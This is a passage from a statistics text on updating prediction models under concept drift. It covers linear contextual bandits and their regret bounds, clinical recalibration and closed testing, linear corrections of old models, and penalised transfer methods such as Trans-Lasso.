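So far the analyst's predictions have not affected which data arrive. Suppose instead that the letting agency chooses one of five vacant flats each day for the top of its website. It learns how many enquiries that flat attracts, but not how many the other four would have attracted. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which an agent sees some information in each round, chooses an action and receives a reward for that action only.

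In a linear bandit, the expected reward is $\varphi(X_t,a)^\top\gamma_t$, where $\varphi(X_t,a)$ is a vector of p features that describes action a in the situation $X_t$. If $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses and $a_t^*$ the best one available, the regret over T rounds is

$$\text{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\varphi(X_t,a_t^*) - \varphi(X_t,a_t)\right)^\top\gamma_t.$$

Regret is the total expected reward that the agent loses because it does not know the coefficients. If the best flat on a given day would bring ten enquiries and the agency picks one that brings seven, that day adds three to the regret.

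To keep regret low, the agent has to try actions whose rewards are uncertain, but not for too long. The standard algorithm, LinUCB, uses past rewards to compute a set of plausible coefficient vectors, then chooses the action with the highest reward predicted by any vector in the set. It can therefore choose an action because its estimated reward is high or because the estimate is very uncertain.

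Lazzaretto's thesis includes an extension of this algorithm, ISD-linUCB, joint work with Peters and Pfister. Before the first round, the agent learns the division and the stable component from $T_0$ historical rounds. In each new round, it repeats the usual adaptation step with all the rewards so far, adding a small penalty so that the estimate is defined from the start. It then chooses the action with the highest plausible reward, given the uncertainty in both components. Because the stable component is already estimated precisely from the historical data, the agent needs to explore only along the drifting directions. If the rewards change too fast for any adaptation, it can use the stable component alone to make cautious choices.

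### Regret bounds

LinUCB has a regret of order $p\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. If the agent knows the stable component and both subspaces exactly, ISD-linUCB reduces this to

$$q\sqrt T,$$

where q is again the number of drifting directions (the thesis writes it as $p_{\text{res}}$). With ten features and three drifting directions, the bound is 3.3 times smaller.

No algorithm can improve on these orders in the worst case. Suppose every feature can take any value between −1 and 1, and every unknown coefficient is either $1/\sqrt T$ or $-1/\sqrt T$. With noise of variance 1, the standard error of a coefficient after T rounds is also about $1/\sqrt T$, so the agent cannot reliably tell its sign. Each wrong sign increases the loss by up to $2/\sqrt T$ per round, which is of order $\sqrt T$ over T rounds. The total loss is therefore of order $p\sqrt T$ with p unknown signs and $q\sqrt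 T$ with q.

When the agent has to estimate the division and the stable component, the bound becomes

$$\sqrt T\left(q + q\sqrt{\frac{T}{\lambda_0T_0}}\left(\sqrt{p-q} + \sqrt{\max(\lambda_0,\,1/\lambda_0)}\right)\right),$$

again up to logarithmic factors. Here $\lambda_0$ is the minimum amount by which the historical features varied in any direction. The bound allows for tilted subspaces but not for wrong labels.

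The added term is proportional to $T/\sqrt{T_0}$, so with a fixed history it grows linearly with the number of new rounds. An error in the fixed part of the model adds to the agent's loss in every round, and the agent never corrects it. To keep the bound at the order of $q\sqrt T$, the history has to grow faster than the number of new rounds, for example like $T^{1.5}$. The history would then be 1,000 rounds for a horizon of 100 and a million for a horizon of 10,000.

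Ignoring constants and logarithms, with p = 10, q = 3 and $\lambda_0$ = 1, the regret bound is lower than LinUCB's if the history is more than about 2.4 times as long as the new period. With 8,000 historical rounds, LinUCB would have the lower bound after about 3,300 new rounds. These figures are only indicative, because upper bounds can exaggerate the regret of either algorithm.

The analysis allows the coefficients to vary throughout the history but assumes that they stay constant during the T new rounds. It therefore covers an agent that enters a new period with changed rewards, but not one whose rewards keep changing as it learns. If the drift continued, the agent would have to combine the division with a method that discards old rounds or gives them less weight.

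### Simulated decisions

In simulations with known subspaces, the agent had 2,000 historical rounds, 100 new ones and five actions to choose from. With ten features, its regret rose roughly in proportion to the number of drifting directions, which ranged from two to eight. With two drifting directions, LinUCB's regret increased linearly as the total number of features rose from three to ten, while ISD-linUCB's stayed about the same. Both results agree with the bounds.

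In the simulation that also measured the tilt of the estimated subspace, the agent had to learn the division before facing 500 new rounds. As the history grew from 1,000 to 8,000 rounds, the regret of ISD-linUCB approached that of an agent that knew the true division. It was lower than the regret of LinUCB at every history length, even when the history was only twice as long as the new period.

The simulations also included two algorithms designed for changing rewards, one with a sliding window and one that discounts old rounds. They did about as well as LinUCB. The coefficients were constant during the new rounds, so no data from those rounds became outdated, and the comparison is weak evidence about the value of these algorithms.

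The historical data were also unusually favourable, because they came from an agent that chose its actions at random. Real records usually come from agents or people who were trying to choose well, which can create correlations between the stable and drifting projections. Suppose the two parts of the expected reward are independent and equally variable across actions, and an agent always chooses the best of five actions. It then chooses an action with a weak stable part only if the drifting part is strong. For Gaussian values, the correlation between the two parts among the chosen actions is about −0.4, compared with the −0.107 that accompanied the loss of a stable direction in the light tunnel. An agency that wanted to use its own records in this way would benefit from choosing some flats at random.

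All the bandit experiments use simulated data, so the light tunnel is the only real system used to test the method in the thesis and the two papers it contains.

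## Fixing in advance which part has drifted

The subspace method learns the drifting directions from past changes, but many analysts have no record of such changes. A hospital that adopts a published risk formula may have only the formula, fitted to one group of patients in one period, and a few outcomes from its own patients. The analyst then has to choose in advance which part of the model to treat as drifting. Medical statisticians have done this for decades, using a short sequence of increasingly thorough updates.

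### From a new intercept to a full refit

Many clinical outcomes are binary, such as death within 30 days. Logistic regression models their log-odds, ln(π/(1−π)), where π is the probability of the outcome, as a constant plus each input times a coefficient. Let the old formula be

$$z(x) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_px_p,$$

where p counts the inputs without the constant. The usual updates are as follows.

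| What the analyst re-estimates | New log-odds | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $z$ | 0 |
| Intercept | $\alpha + z$ | 1 |
| Intercept and slope | $\alpha + s z$ | 2 |
| Selected coefficients as well | $\alpha + s z + \sum_{j\in S} d_j x_j$ | 2 + number of inputs in S |
| Everything | $\alpha + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ | p + 1 |

A new intercept corrects for a change in baseline risk that the inputs do not explain. It multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the ranking of patients stays the same. A new slope multiplies all the old coefficients by the same factor, which strengthens or weakens their effects in proportion. Statisticians call these two updates recalibration. Recalibration treats the relative sizes of the old coefficients as stable and allows drift in only two directions, the constant and the old coefficient vector.

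In the linear case, the analyst subtracted the stable prediction from the outcome. That does not work when the outcome is 0 or 1, so the analyst enters z as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1, and fits only the rest of the model.

Suppose a formula predicts a 10% risk of death for 50 new patients and a 40% risk for another 50 (the figures are invented). That makes 25 expected deaths, but only 15 patients die, 4 in the first group and 11 in the second. The old log-odds are −2.20 and −0.41. The maximum-likelihood intercept makes the expected number of deaths equal to the observed number:

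$$\frac{50}{1+e^{2.20-\alpha}} + \frac{50}{1+e^{0.41-\alpha}} = 15.$$

The solution is α = −0.70, and the updated risks are 5% and 25%. If the analyst also re-estimates the slope, the two parameters can match both groups exactly, with α = −1.00, s = 0.66 and risks of 8% and 22%.

The standard error of α in the first update is 0.29, so the baseline risk has almost certainly fallen. The slope estimate differs from 1 by only about its standard error of 0.35, and a difference of one standard error is the break-even point for refitting. The 15 deaths are therefore enough to re-estimate the intercept, but not to settle whether the slope should be refitted.

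### How many events each step needs

The variance of the new intercept is one divided by the sum of π(1−π) over the new patients. A patient with a 10% risk adds 0.09 to this sum, and one with a 1% risk adds only 0.01. When the outcome is rare, precision therefore depends mostly on the number of events.

Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, updated a published model of death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model came from a study of 3,339 patients. They drew updating samples from a much larger trial, from 200 patients (14 deaths) up to 10,000 patients (700 deaths), and tested the updated models on other patients. They preferred updates with few parameters. They advised re-estimating individual coefficients only with relatively large samples and with shrinkage, that is, pulling the new coefficients towards their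 recalibrated values. Steyerberg (2019), in *Updating for a New Setting*, warns that a full refit might replace "reliable but slightly biased estimates by unbiased but very unreliable ones".

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026, *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it to the surveys of 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The score used 14 predictors, such as bullying and short sleep, to estimate whether a student had reported a suicide attempt in the past year. Its area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen student who reported an attempt scores higher than one who did not, stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. But the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys.

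With 250 new labels, which included 19 to 27 attempts, a full refit lowered the median area under the curve by 0.036 to 0.043. Updating the intercept did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions. Most predictors had three categories, so the refit had about 30 coefficients and less than one attempt per coefficient. The refit already used ridge regression, and changing the penalty strength did not remove the problem.

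Updating even one parameter takes a fair number of labels if the probabilities have to be accurate. Ma and colleagues called a score closely calibrated if its remaining intercept error was at most 0.10 and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. Intercept updates met this standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 labels and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. These rates are probably too favourable for a single update, because each repetition combined predictions from five separately updated models, whose errors partly cancel. With 1,000 labels and about 100 attempts, the standard error of one intercept is roughly 0.12, so the estimate would fall within 0.10 of the true value only about 60% of the time.

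A very small sample can make it impossible to re-estimate the intercept. If 3% of patients have the outcome, there is a 5% chance that none of 100 new patients has it, and then no finite intercept fits the data. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study that uses local samples of 100 and 500 cases, counts samples in which every case has the same outcome as failures.

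The students' survey suited intercept updates because the ranking of risks hardly changed. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated 2,592 scenarios with different kinds of change. Updating the intercept alone, or the intercept and slope together, often beat fitting a model to the target population alone. However, intercept updates did poorly when the effects of predictors had changed, and updating both gave less stable calibration. Weighting the old cases by their similarity to the new ones performed most consistently. The target population supplied at least a quarter of the data in every scenario, so the results provide little evidence about how these methods perform with thousands of old cases and a few dozen new ones.

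An analyst may not even have enough data to tell whether the old model still works. Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005), in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, suggest at least 100 events and 100 non-events for such a check. In their scenarios, detecting a large fall in the area under the curve, from 0.83 to 0.73, took 81 to 106 events.

### Choosing the step by closed testing

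An analyst who tests each update separately against the old model has several chances of a false alarm. The closed testing procedure of Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, keeps the overall rate of false alarms near a chosen level, usually 5%. It always compares the full refit with something simpler:

1. Test the full refit against the old model, with p + 1 degrees of freedom (the number of additional free parameters). If the difference is not significant, keep the old model.
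2. Otherwise, test the full refit against the intercept update, with p degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, update only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, test the full refit against the update of intercept and slope, with p − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, use that update, and if it is, use the full refit.

Each test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. If the simpler model is correct, the statistic is on average about equal to its degrees of freedom. Vergouwe and colleagues applied the procedure to three clinical models.

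| | Harmless prostate cancer | Death after brain injury | Serious infection in children with fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients (events) | 278 (136) | 822 (281) | 2,019 (223) |
| Refit against old model | 326 (8 degrees of freedom) | 27 (9) | 36 (13) |
| Refit against new intercept | 7.3 (7) | 27 (8) | 34 (12) |
| Refit against new intercept and slope | not needed | 18 (7) | 33 (11) |
| Result | new intercept | full refit | full refit |

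The prostate model came from hospital patients, 20% of whom had a harmless cancer. In the new group, from a screening programme, the share was 49%. The model's log-odds had to rise by 2.58, which turns a prediction of 7% into 50%, but its slope was 1.01, almost exactly the ideal value of 1. A full refit changed several coefficients considerably, one of them from −0.05 to −1.74, but most of this change was noise. After a correction for overfitting, the refit had a slope of 0.86, meaning that its predictions were too extreme. With only the first 100 patients, the slope was 0.76.

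The death rate in the brain-injury data was also higher than in the original study (34% versus 24%), but the intercept needed no change because the inputs already accounted for the difference. The slope was 1.25, so the old effects were too weak for these patients.

In the second and third examples, the procedure led to a full refit that hardly improved the predictions. The area under the curve rose from 0.84 to 0.85 in the second and from 0.76 to 0.77 in the third. As in the linear case, a significant change is not always worth re-estimating. Refitting improves predictions on average when the test statistic is more than twice its degrees of freedom, which is the one-standard-error rule applied to several coefficients together. For seven coefficients this threshold is 14, the same as for the 5% test. The test is stricter for a single coefficient (3.8 instead of 2) and more lenient for eleven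 (19.7 instead of 22). With many coefficients, closed testing can therefore lead to a refit that makes predictions slightly worse.

Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, extended the procedure to outcomes with more than two categories. The procedure again favoured re-estimating individual coefficients, although recalibration had already brought a strong improvement.

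To measure false alarms, Vergouwe and colleagues ran simulations in which the starting formula was already correct. The false-alarm rate was 7% to 8% with five events per coefficient and 5% to 6% with twenty. In the prostate example with five events per coefficient, the mean squared error of the coefficients was 8.0 for a full refit and 1.0 for closed testing. These simulations show how much error an unnecessary refit can add, but not how often closed testing misses a necessary one.

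After an update, the analyst needs fresh data to check it. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* applied closed testing to a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Updating only the intercept left the slope wrong, while updating both gave a calibration slope of exactly 1. The fit guarantees that value on the data used for the update, even if the model is poorly calibrated for later patients. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) proves more generally that the errors an update has fitted are exactly those that cannot be detected in the data used for the update.

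### Adding a linear correction to any old model

Recalibration treats the old model as a single number per patient. Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *A linear adjustment-based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, allow the correction to depend on the inputs as well. They assume that

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f_{\text{old}}(x) + \beta^\top T(x),$$

where $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ are the log-odds before and after the change. The analyst chooses T(x), a list of k features whose effects may have changed, and estimates the k coefficients in β from the new data. The old model can be of any kind, including a random forest or a neural network, because the analyst needs only its prediction for each new case.

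The estimation is a logistic regression of the new outcomes on T(x), with the old model's log-odds as a fixed offset. If T(x) is the constant 1, this is the intercept update. If T(x) = (1, age), the baseline risk and the effect of age can change, while everything else in the old model, including any interactions between inputs, stays the same.

The choice of T determines whether the history contributes anything. If the old model is a logistic regression and T contains the constant and all of that model's inputs, β can cancel every old coefficient, and the result is the same as fitting the new data alone. The method gains accuracy only if T is shorter than the old model's list of inputs, or if the old model contains structure that T cannot express.

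Maity and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the error of the resulting classifier. A large-sample approximation for the log-odds shows where the error comes from. If each squared error has weight π(1−π), the average error is about

$$E_{\text{old}} + \frac{k}{m}.$$

Here $E_{\text{old}}$ is the part of the old model's estimation error that T cannot express. Fitting β corrects the rest. For example, a badly estimated old intercept does not matter if T contains a constant. The second term is the same as in the linear case, with k in place of the number of drifting directions and a noise variance of 1.

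The gain can be large when the old relation is complicated. If analysts know only that the log-odds are a smooth function of four inputs with two derivatives, the best possible squared error from n cases shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 for 10,000 old cases and 0.1 for 100 new ones. With k = 2, the corrected old model has an error of about 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, less than a third of the error of a flexible fit to the new cases alone. The fit to new cases alone becomes as accurate only when there are about as many new cases as old ones.

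Maity and colleagues also describe a variant that fits the old model and the correction jointly. With a loss function ℓ such as the negative log-likelihood, the analyst chooses f and β to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{old}} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \sum_{\text{new}} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i) + \beta^\top T(x_i)\big).$$

If f is a logistic regression, this is a single regression on all the cases, in which the features in T have an extra effect in the new cases only. The new cases then also help to estimate the shared part. With 2,000 old cases and 100 similar new ones, they reduce the variance of that estimate by only about 5%, but the gain is larger when the history is short. The joint fit requires the original records, which a hospital with only a published formula does not have. It also allows an error in the choice of T to affect the shared part, which the fixed offset prevents.

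### Mortality in the UK Biobank

Maity and colleagues tried the method on the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers. They predicted mortality among British Asians by borrowing data from the much larger group of white participants. The groups are different populations rather than different periods, but the statistical problem is the same. Of the 10,699 Asian participants, only about 250 (2.337%) had died.

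They compared the adjusted model with one fitted only to the white participants and one fitted only to the Asian participants. With 250 deaths, a 25-coefficient regression fitted only to the Asian participants would have ten deaths per coefficient, but a single intercept correction would have a standard error of only about 0.06.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because so few participants died. A rule that predicts survival for everyone is right for 97.7% of the Asian participants but identifies no deaths. Measures that focus on the deaths are more informative but imprecise. If a model detects about half of the deaths, the standard error of that share is about three percentage points with all 250 deaths in the test data and about seven with 50. Comparing the models on the same people reduces the uncertainty in their difference, but a gap of a few points would still be weak evidence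 that one model is better. The analysis is best read as showing that the method can be applied to real records.

### When the correction leaves out a changed effect

The approximation above assumes that T contains every feature whose effect has changed. To see what happens otherwise, suppose a risk model has two yes-or-no inputs, old age and a blood marker, each present in half the patients and independent of the other. The old log-odds are

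−3 + 1.5 × age + 1.5 × marker.

Then a new treatment removes the extra risk associated with the marker, and nothing else changes. The table shows the risks after each update, assuming there are enough new cases to make sampling error negligible.

| Patient | Old model | New intercept | New intercept and slope | True new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.7% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Old age only | 18.2% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 18.2% |
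| Marker only | 18.2% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Both | 50.0% | 28.1% | 19.1% | 18.2% |

The intercept update gets the average risk right, at 11.5%, but it does so by lowering every patient's predicted risk, as if the treatment had helped everyone. The old model was still exactly right for patients without the marker, and the update cuts their predicted risks by more than half.

Adding a slope helps most patients but leaves the main error in place. Old patients without the marker and younger patients with it had the same score in the old model, so every recalibration gives them the same new risk, although one group's true risk is now almost four times the other's. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* states the general result that no recalibration of a model's output can repair such errors, and that the analyst has to retrain the model or add information. Fitting with T(x) = (1, marker)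 recovers the true risks and uses the same number of parameters as updating the intercept and slope.

Leaving a changed feature out of the update causes an error that more new cases do not reduce, as does treating a drifting direction as stable. If there is a specific reason to suspect that a feature has changed, such as a new treatment or laboratory test, it therefore makes sense to include that feature once the sample contains enough events.

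Checking predictions by subgroup can reveal an omission that does not show in the overall average. In the example, the model with the new intercept predicts 46 deaths among 400 new patients, 100 of each kind, which matches the true expected number. But it predicts 10 deaths among the 200 patients without the marker and 36 among the 200 with it, while the true expected number is 23 in each group. With only 40 new patients, it predicts 1 and 3.6 deaths against a true expected 2.3 in each group, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

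## Assuming only that the change is small or sparse

Recalibration and linear corrections require the analyst to choose in advance which part of the model may change. The methods in this section let every coefficient change but penalise departures from the historical model. They assume either that the total change is small or that it affects only a few coefficients, without specifying which ones.

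### A squared penalty on movement

Let $\beta_{\text{old}}$ contain the historical coefficients. The simplest method minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\beta-\beta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2,$$

where the first sum runs over the m new cases and the second term is λ times the sum of the squared changes. With λ = 0 this is the new-data-only fit, and with a very large λ it returns the old model. It is ridge regression with the old coefficients in place of zero as the point of attraction. For any positive λ it has a unique solution, even with fewer new cases than coefficients.

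The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief about the change. Suppose the analyst expects each coefficient to have changed by a random amount drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance ω². If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the most probable coefficients given the new data minimise the penalised expression with λ = σ²/ω². An analyst who expects large changes therefore uses a small penalty.

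For a single coefficient, the best compromise has a simple formula. Let d be the true change and s the variance of the new estimate, and treat the old value as exact. If the analyst gives weight w to the new estimate and 1 − w to the old value, the mean squared error is

$$w^2 s + (1-w)^2 d^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight and the resulting error:

$$w = \frac{d^2}{d^2+s}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{d^2 s}{d^2+s}.$$

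If d² and s are both 0.04, keeping the old value gives the same error as refitting, 0.04. The best compromise then gives each estimate a weight of one half, which reduces the error to 0.02. This is the point where compromising gains the most over the better of the two options. If the change is three standard errors instead of one, the best compromise has an error of 0.036, only slightly below the 0.04 from refitting.

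Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, derive the same weight for the mean of a small sample, with an extra term for the sampling error of the old mean. They wrote the paper at Google, which wanted to combine a small random panel of consumers with a larger panel of volunteers. They show that when the old sample is very large, the best weighting improves the estimate as much as σ²/d² additional new observations would. For a regression coefficient whose input has variance v, the corresponding number is σ²/(vd²), which is also the sample size at which freezing and refitting are equally accurate.

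In the rent example, this number was 56 for the price per square metre, which had fallen from 15 to 14 dollars. With the best weight, eight new leases combined with the old value therefore estimate that price as precisely as 64 new leases would alone. For the distance coefficient, which changed much more, the number was only 1.2. The number doesn't grow as new data arrive, so the old value matters less and less.

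### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The best weight depends on d, which the analyst does not know. The squared gap between the new estimate and the old value exceeds d² by s on average, so the analyst can subtract s from the squared gap before computing the weight, and keep the old value if the result is negative.

With a single coefficient, any such rule can do worse than using the new data alone. Chen and colleagues simulated estimating a mean from 100 new and 1,000 old observations. Every data-driven rule they tried beat the new data alone when the change was small but did worse over some range of larger changes. The rule with the highest maximum error used a 5% significance test to choose between pooling all the data and discarding the old sample.

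More coefficients provide more evidence about the overall size of the change. Chen and colleagues prove that, however large the change, a data-driven weighting has a lower expected error than a fit to the new data alone if the model has at least five coefficients, the new sample has at least ten more cases than coefficients, and the noise is Gaussian. The gain is greatest when the change is small. The guarantee applies to the total error, so the estimates of individual coefficients can still get worse.

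Their simulations show how much the penalty's strength matters. With ten coefficients, 1,000 new cases, 10,000 old ones and no actual change, fitting only the new data gave 3.18 times the error of the best possible penalty, while a penalty chosen by a corrected Akaike criterion, which balances fit against flexibility, gave 1.15 times.

### One large change or many small ones

The squared penalty cannot take advantage of a change that affects only a few coefficients. It depends on the sum of squares, so one change of 1 costs as much as ten changes of 0.32. The alternative is to penalise the sum of the absolute changes,

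$$\lambda\sum_{j}\lvert\beta_j-\beta_{\text{old},j}\rvert.$$

If the inputs are uncorrelated, this penalty sets every estimated change smaller than a threshold e to zero and shrinks the others by e. The table compares the two penalties for ten uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, where each new estimate has a variance of 0.04. For each case, it uses the best strength of each penalty.

| True change | Old model | New-data-only fit | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
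|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient by 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| All ten by 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The absolute penalty more than halves the error when the change is concentrated, but it is hardly better than using the new data alone when the change is spread evenly. With a concentrated change, an analyst who knew which coefficient had changed would have an error of 0.04, so not knowing adds 0.09 to the error.

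The absolute penalty also limits the error that a very large change can cause. It moves each new estimate towards the old value by at most e, while a squared penalty of fixed strength moves it by a fixed share of the gap, however wide. Cai and Pu (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression*, apply the same kind of limit to whole curves. They put a confidence band around the curve fitted to the new data. Their estimate follows a more precise but possibly biased curve where that curve lies inside the band, and the nearest edge of the band where it lies outside.

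Cai and Pu also show how small the change must be for old data to help. Let ε be the average absolute difference between the old and new curves after a polynomial correction, and let m be the number of new cases. For one input and a curve with two derivatives, old data improve the achievable accuracy only if ε is below about $m^{-2/5}$ and the old data are more numerous or follow a smoother curve. Ignoring constants, this limit is 0.16 with 100 new cases and 0.025 with 10,000. If the curves differ by a fixed amount that a polynomial cannot correct, the old data therefore stop improving the achievable accuracy once there are enough new cases.

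*Transfer Learning via $\ell_1$ Regularization* (2020) applies the absolute penalty to concept drift, penalizing both the changes in the coefficients and the coefficients themselves. Only a few coefficients then change at each update, and if the relation is stable, the whole model can stay exactly the same.

### Trans-Lasso

These penalties become more important when a model has hundreds of inputs and fewer new cases than coefficients. The standard tool for such data is the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It sets most coefficients to zero and works well if only a few inputs matter. *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* (Li, Cai and Li, 2020) introduced Trans-Lasso, which adds old data in two steps.

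1. Fit a lasso to all n old and m new cases together. The resulting coefficients $\hat w$ are precise but biased towards the old relation.
2. Using the new cases only, estimate a correction δ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(y_i - x_i^\top(\hat w+\delta)\right)^2 + \lambda_\delta\sum_j\lvert\delta_j\rvert.$$

The final estimate is $\hat w + \hat\delta$. The penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{\log p/(n+m)}$ in the first step and to $\sqrt{\log p/m}$ in the second. The correction is penalized more heavily because it is estimated from fewer cases.

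*Predicting with Proxies* (2018) presents an earlier two-step method, which assumes one large old dataset and a sparse difference between the old and new models. The method provably needs exponentially fewer new cases, in terms of the number of inputs, to match the accuracy of averaging or reweighting. Li and colleagues allow several old datasets, each of which can have fewer cases than inputs.

Let r be the number of nonzero coefficients in the new model, and let h be an upper limit on the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new coefficients. If the old datasets all satisfy this limit, the squared error of the coefficients is of the order

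$$\frac{r\log p}{n+m} + \min\left(\frac{r\log p}{m},\; h\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{m}},\; h^2\right).$$

The first term is the error the analyst would have if all n + m cases followed the new relation. The second is the extra error caused by the change. Its three entries are the errors from fitting a lasso to the new data alone, from estimating a change of total size h, and from not correcting at all. Li and colleagues prove that no method has a better worst-case rate.

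The rate is better than that of the new-data-only lasso if n is much larger than m and

$$h \ll r\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{m}}.$$

Li and colleagues print a weaker condition that does not follow from their formula; the one above matches the later theory for generalized linear models. Their simulations have 500 inputs, 16 nonzero coefficients, 150 new cases and up to 2,000 old ones. Ignoring constants, the rate for the lasso fitted only to new data is 0.66. The rate for Trans-Lasso is 0.17 if two coefficients differ by 0.3 each, and 0.41 if six do. With twelve such differences it is 0.71, so Trans-Lasso no longer has an advantage.

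The theory first assumes that the inputs have the same covariance matrix in all datasets. If the matrices differ, a factor that measures the difference multiplies h, so the old data must be closer to the new relation to be useful.

### Leaving out old data that differ too much

The discussion so far has assumed that the analyst knows which old datasets are similar enough to use. When the analyst doesn't know, Trans-Lasso first ranks the K old datasets by a rough measure of how much each differs from the new data. For each input, it calculates the average product of input and outcome in the old dataset and in half of the new cases, then takes the difference between the two averages. It sums the squares of only the largest differences, because with hundreds of inputs the rest are mostly noise.

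The ranking gives K + 1 candidate sets: no old data, the most similar dataset, the two most similar, and so on up to all K. Trans-Lasso fits a model with each set, then weights the models so that their combination predicts the other half of the new cases well. Because one candidate uses no old data, even very misleading datasets can add only an error of order (log K)/m to that of a lasso on half of the new cases. With K = 20 and m = 150, (log K)/m is 0.02. Trying all combinations of datasets would raise the added error to the order of K/m, or 0.13.

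The measure does not isolate concept shift, because the average product of input and outcome also changes if the covariances of the inputs change. A dataset with exactly the right coefficients can therefore rank low.

In the simulations, a version of Trans-Lasso that used all 20 old datasets did worse than the lasso when few of them were similar. Trans-Lasso itself did about as well as a version that knew the right datasets, except in some settings where similar datasets differed in twelve coefficients and unsuitable ones in fifty. In those settings, its ranking of the datasets no longer separated the two groups.

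Li and colleagues also predicted the activity of one gene from that of 1,079 others in various brain tissues. Each tissue had 126 to 237 samples, and the other tissues supplied about 15,000 more. Trans-Lasso's prediction error was on average 17% lower than the lasso's. In the frontal cortex, using all the other tissues could be worse than using none, but Trans-Lasso still had the smallest error. These comparisons are between tissues, not periods, so they show that the selection works but not how often past periods are worth keeping.

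*Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Tian and Feng, 2021) extends the two steps to logistic regression and related models. Its method, transGLM, uses a more direct test to select old datasets. It splits the new cases into three parts, fits a model to one old dataset plus two of the parts, and measures the loss on the third. It repeats this with each part held out in turn, and keeps the old dataset if the average loss is not clearly higher than that of a lasso fitted to the new cases alone.

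In simulations with 2,000 inputs, 200 new cases and ten old datasets of 200 cases each, this selection performed almost as well as knowing the right datasets. The same two steps with all ten datasets did worse than using the new data alone when most of the old datasets were unsuitable. Protection against this negative transfer comes from the selection, not from the second step. Tian and Feng's bound on the error of the two steps keeps growing with h, past the error of the lasso fitted to the new data alone.

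### Sparse changes and rotated changes

Whether a change is sparse depends on how the analyst writes the model. In the rent example, two coefficients change in the original form, but only one changes if the agency measures distance from the pivot. The absolute penalty can take advantage of the pivot form but not the original one, and it doesn't help the analyst find the better form.

The example with the turned axes shows the effect of using the wrong coordinates. The last historical coefficients were (1.87, 1.23) and the new ones are (−0.30, 2.48). The single new case had inputs (2, 1) and outcome 2.2, while the old model predicts 4.97. With a squared penalty and λ = 1, the updated coefficients are (0.95, 0.77). The second coefficient has fallen although it should have doubled, because with this penalty one case can move the coefficients only in the direction of its own inputs. The absolute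 penalty would change only the first coefficient. The divided fit, which was given the drifting direction, produced (−0.08, 2.35).

The subspace method is therefore better suited to changes that move many coefficients together, if the history contains earlier changes of the same kind. In the ten-input simulation, three numbers describe the drift, but every original coefficient moves, so the change is not sparse.

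Penalties on the original coefficients suit changes with separate causes, such as a new laboratory test that alters the meaning of one measurement. They need no record of past drift, so if one of 500 coefficients changes for the first time, Trans-Lasso could still find it, while the subspace method would treat it as stable. But searching all the coefficients makes small changes hard to detect. With 500 unchanged coefficients, chance alone typically makes the largest estimated change a little over three standard errors. A real change has to be larger than that to stand out, whereas re-estimating a direction chosen in advance helps once the change along it exceeds one standard error.

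The analyst can combine the two ideas by rotating the inputs to axes estimated from the old data and then penalising changes along those axes.

### Functional regression without negative transfer

Hu and Lin (2025), in *Transfer Learning Meets Functional Linear Regression*, use this combination for inputs that are whole curves, such as a month of share prices. The model is

$$Y = \text{constant} + \int b(t)\,X(t)\,dt + \text{noise},$$

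where the slope function b(t) gives the effect of the curve at each time t. A curve has infinitely many points, so the analyst describes it by its scores on a limited number of principal components, the uncorrelated patterns that account for most of the variation between curves. Hu and Lin estimate the components from the old data, regress the old outcomes on the scores, and then correct the coefficients on the new data with an absolute penalty.

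They prove that, with suitable settings, the old data never worsen the rate at which the error shrinks, however much the slope function has changed. The main condition is that the old and new curves have the same principal components, although the variances along them may differ. The subspace method similarly requires projections that stay uncorrelated. The variances and the slope coefficients must also fall fast enough from one component to the next.

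Let the variance of the kth component fall like $k^{-\alpha}$ and its slope coefficient at least as fast as $k^{-\kappa}$, with κ > α/2 + 1. The best rate from x cases without transfer is then

$$R(x) = x^{-(2\kappa-1)/(\alpha+2\kappa)}.$$

If h again limits the sum of the absolute changes, there are three cases.

| Size of the change | Rate of the squared error |
|---|---|
| h² below R(n) | R(n), as if all the old data followed the new relation |
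| h² between R(n) and R(m) | h² |
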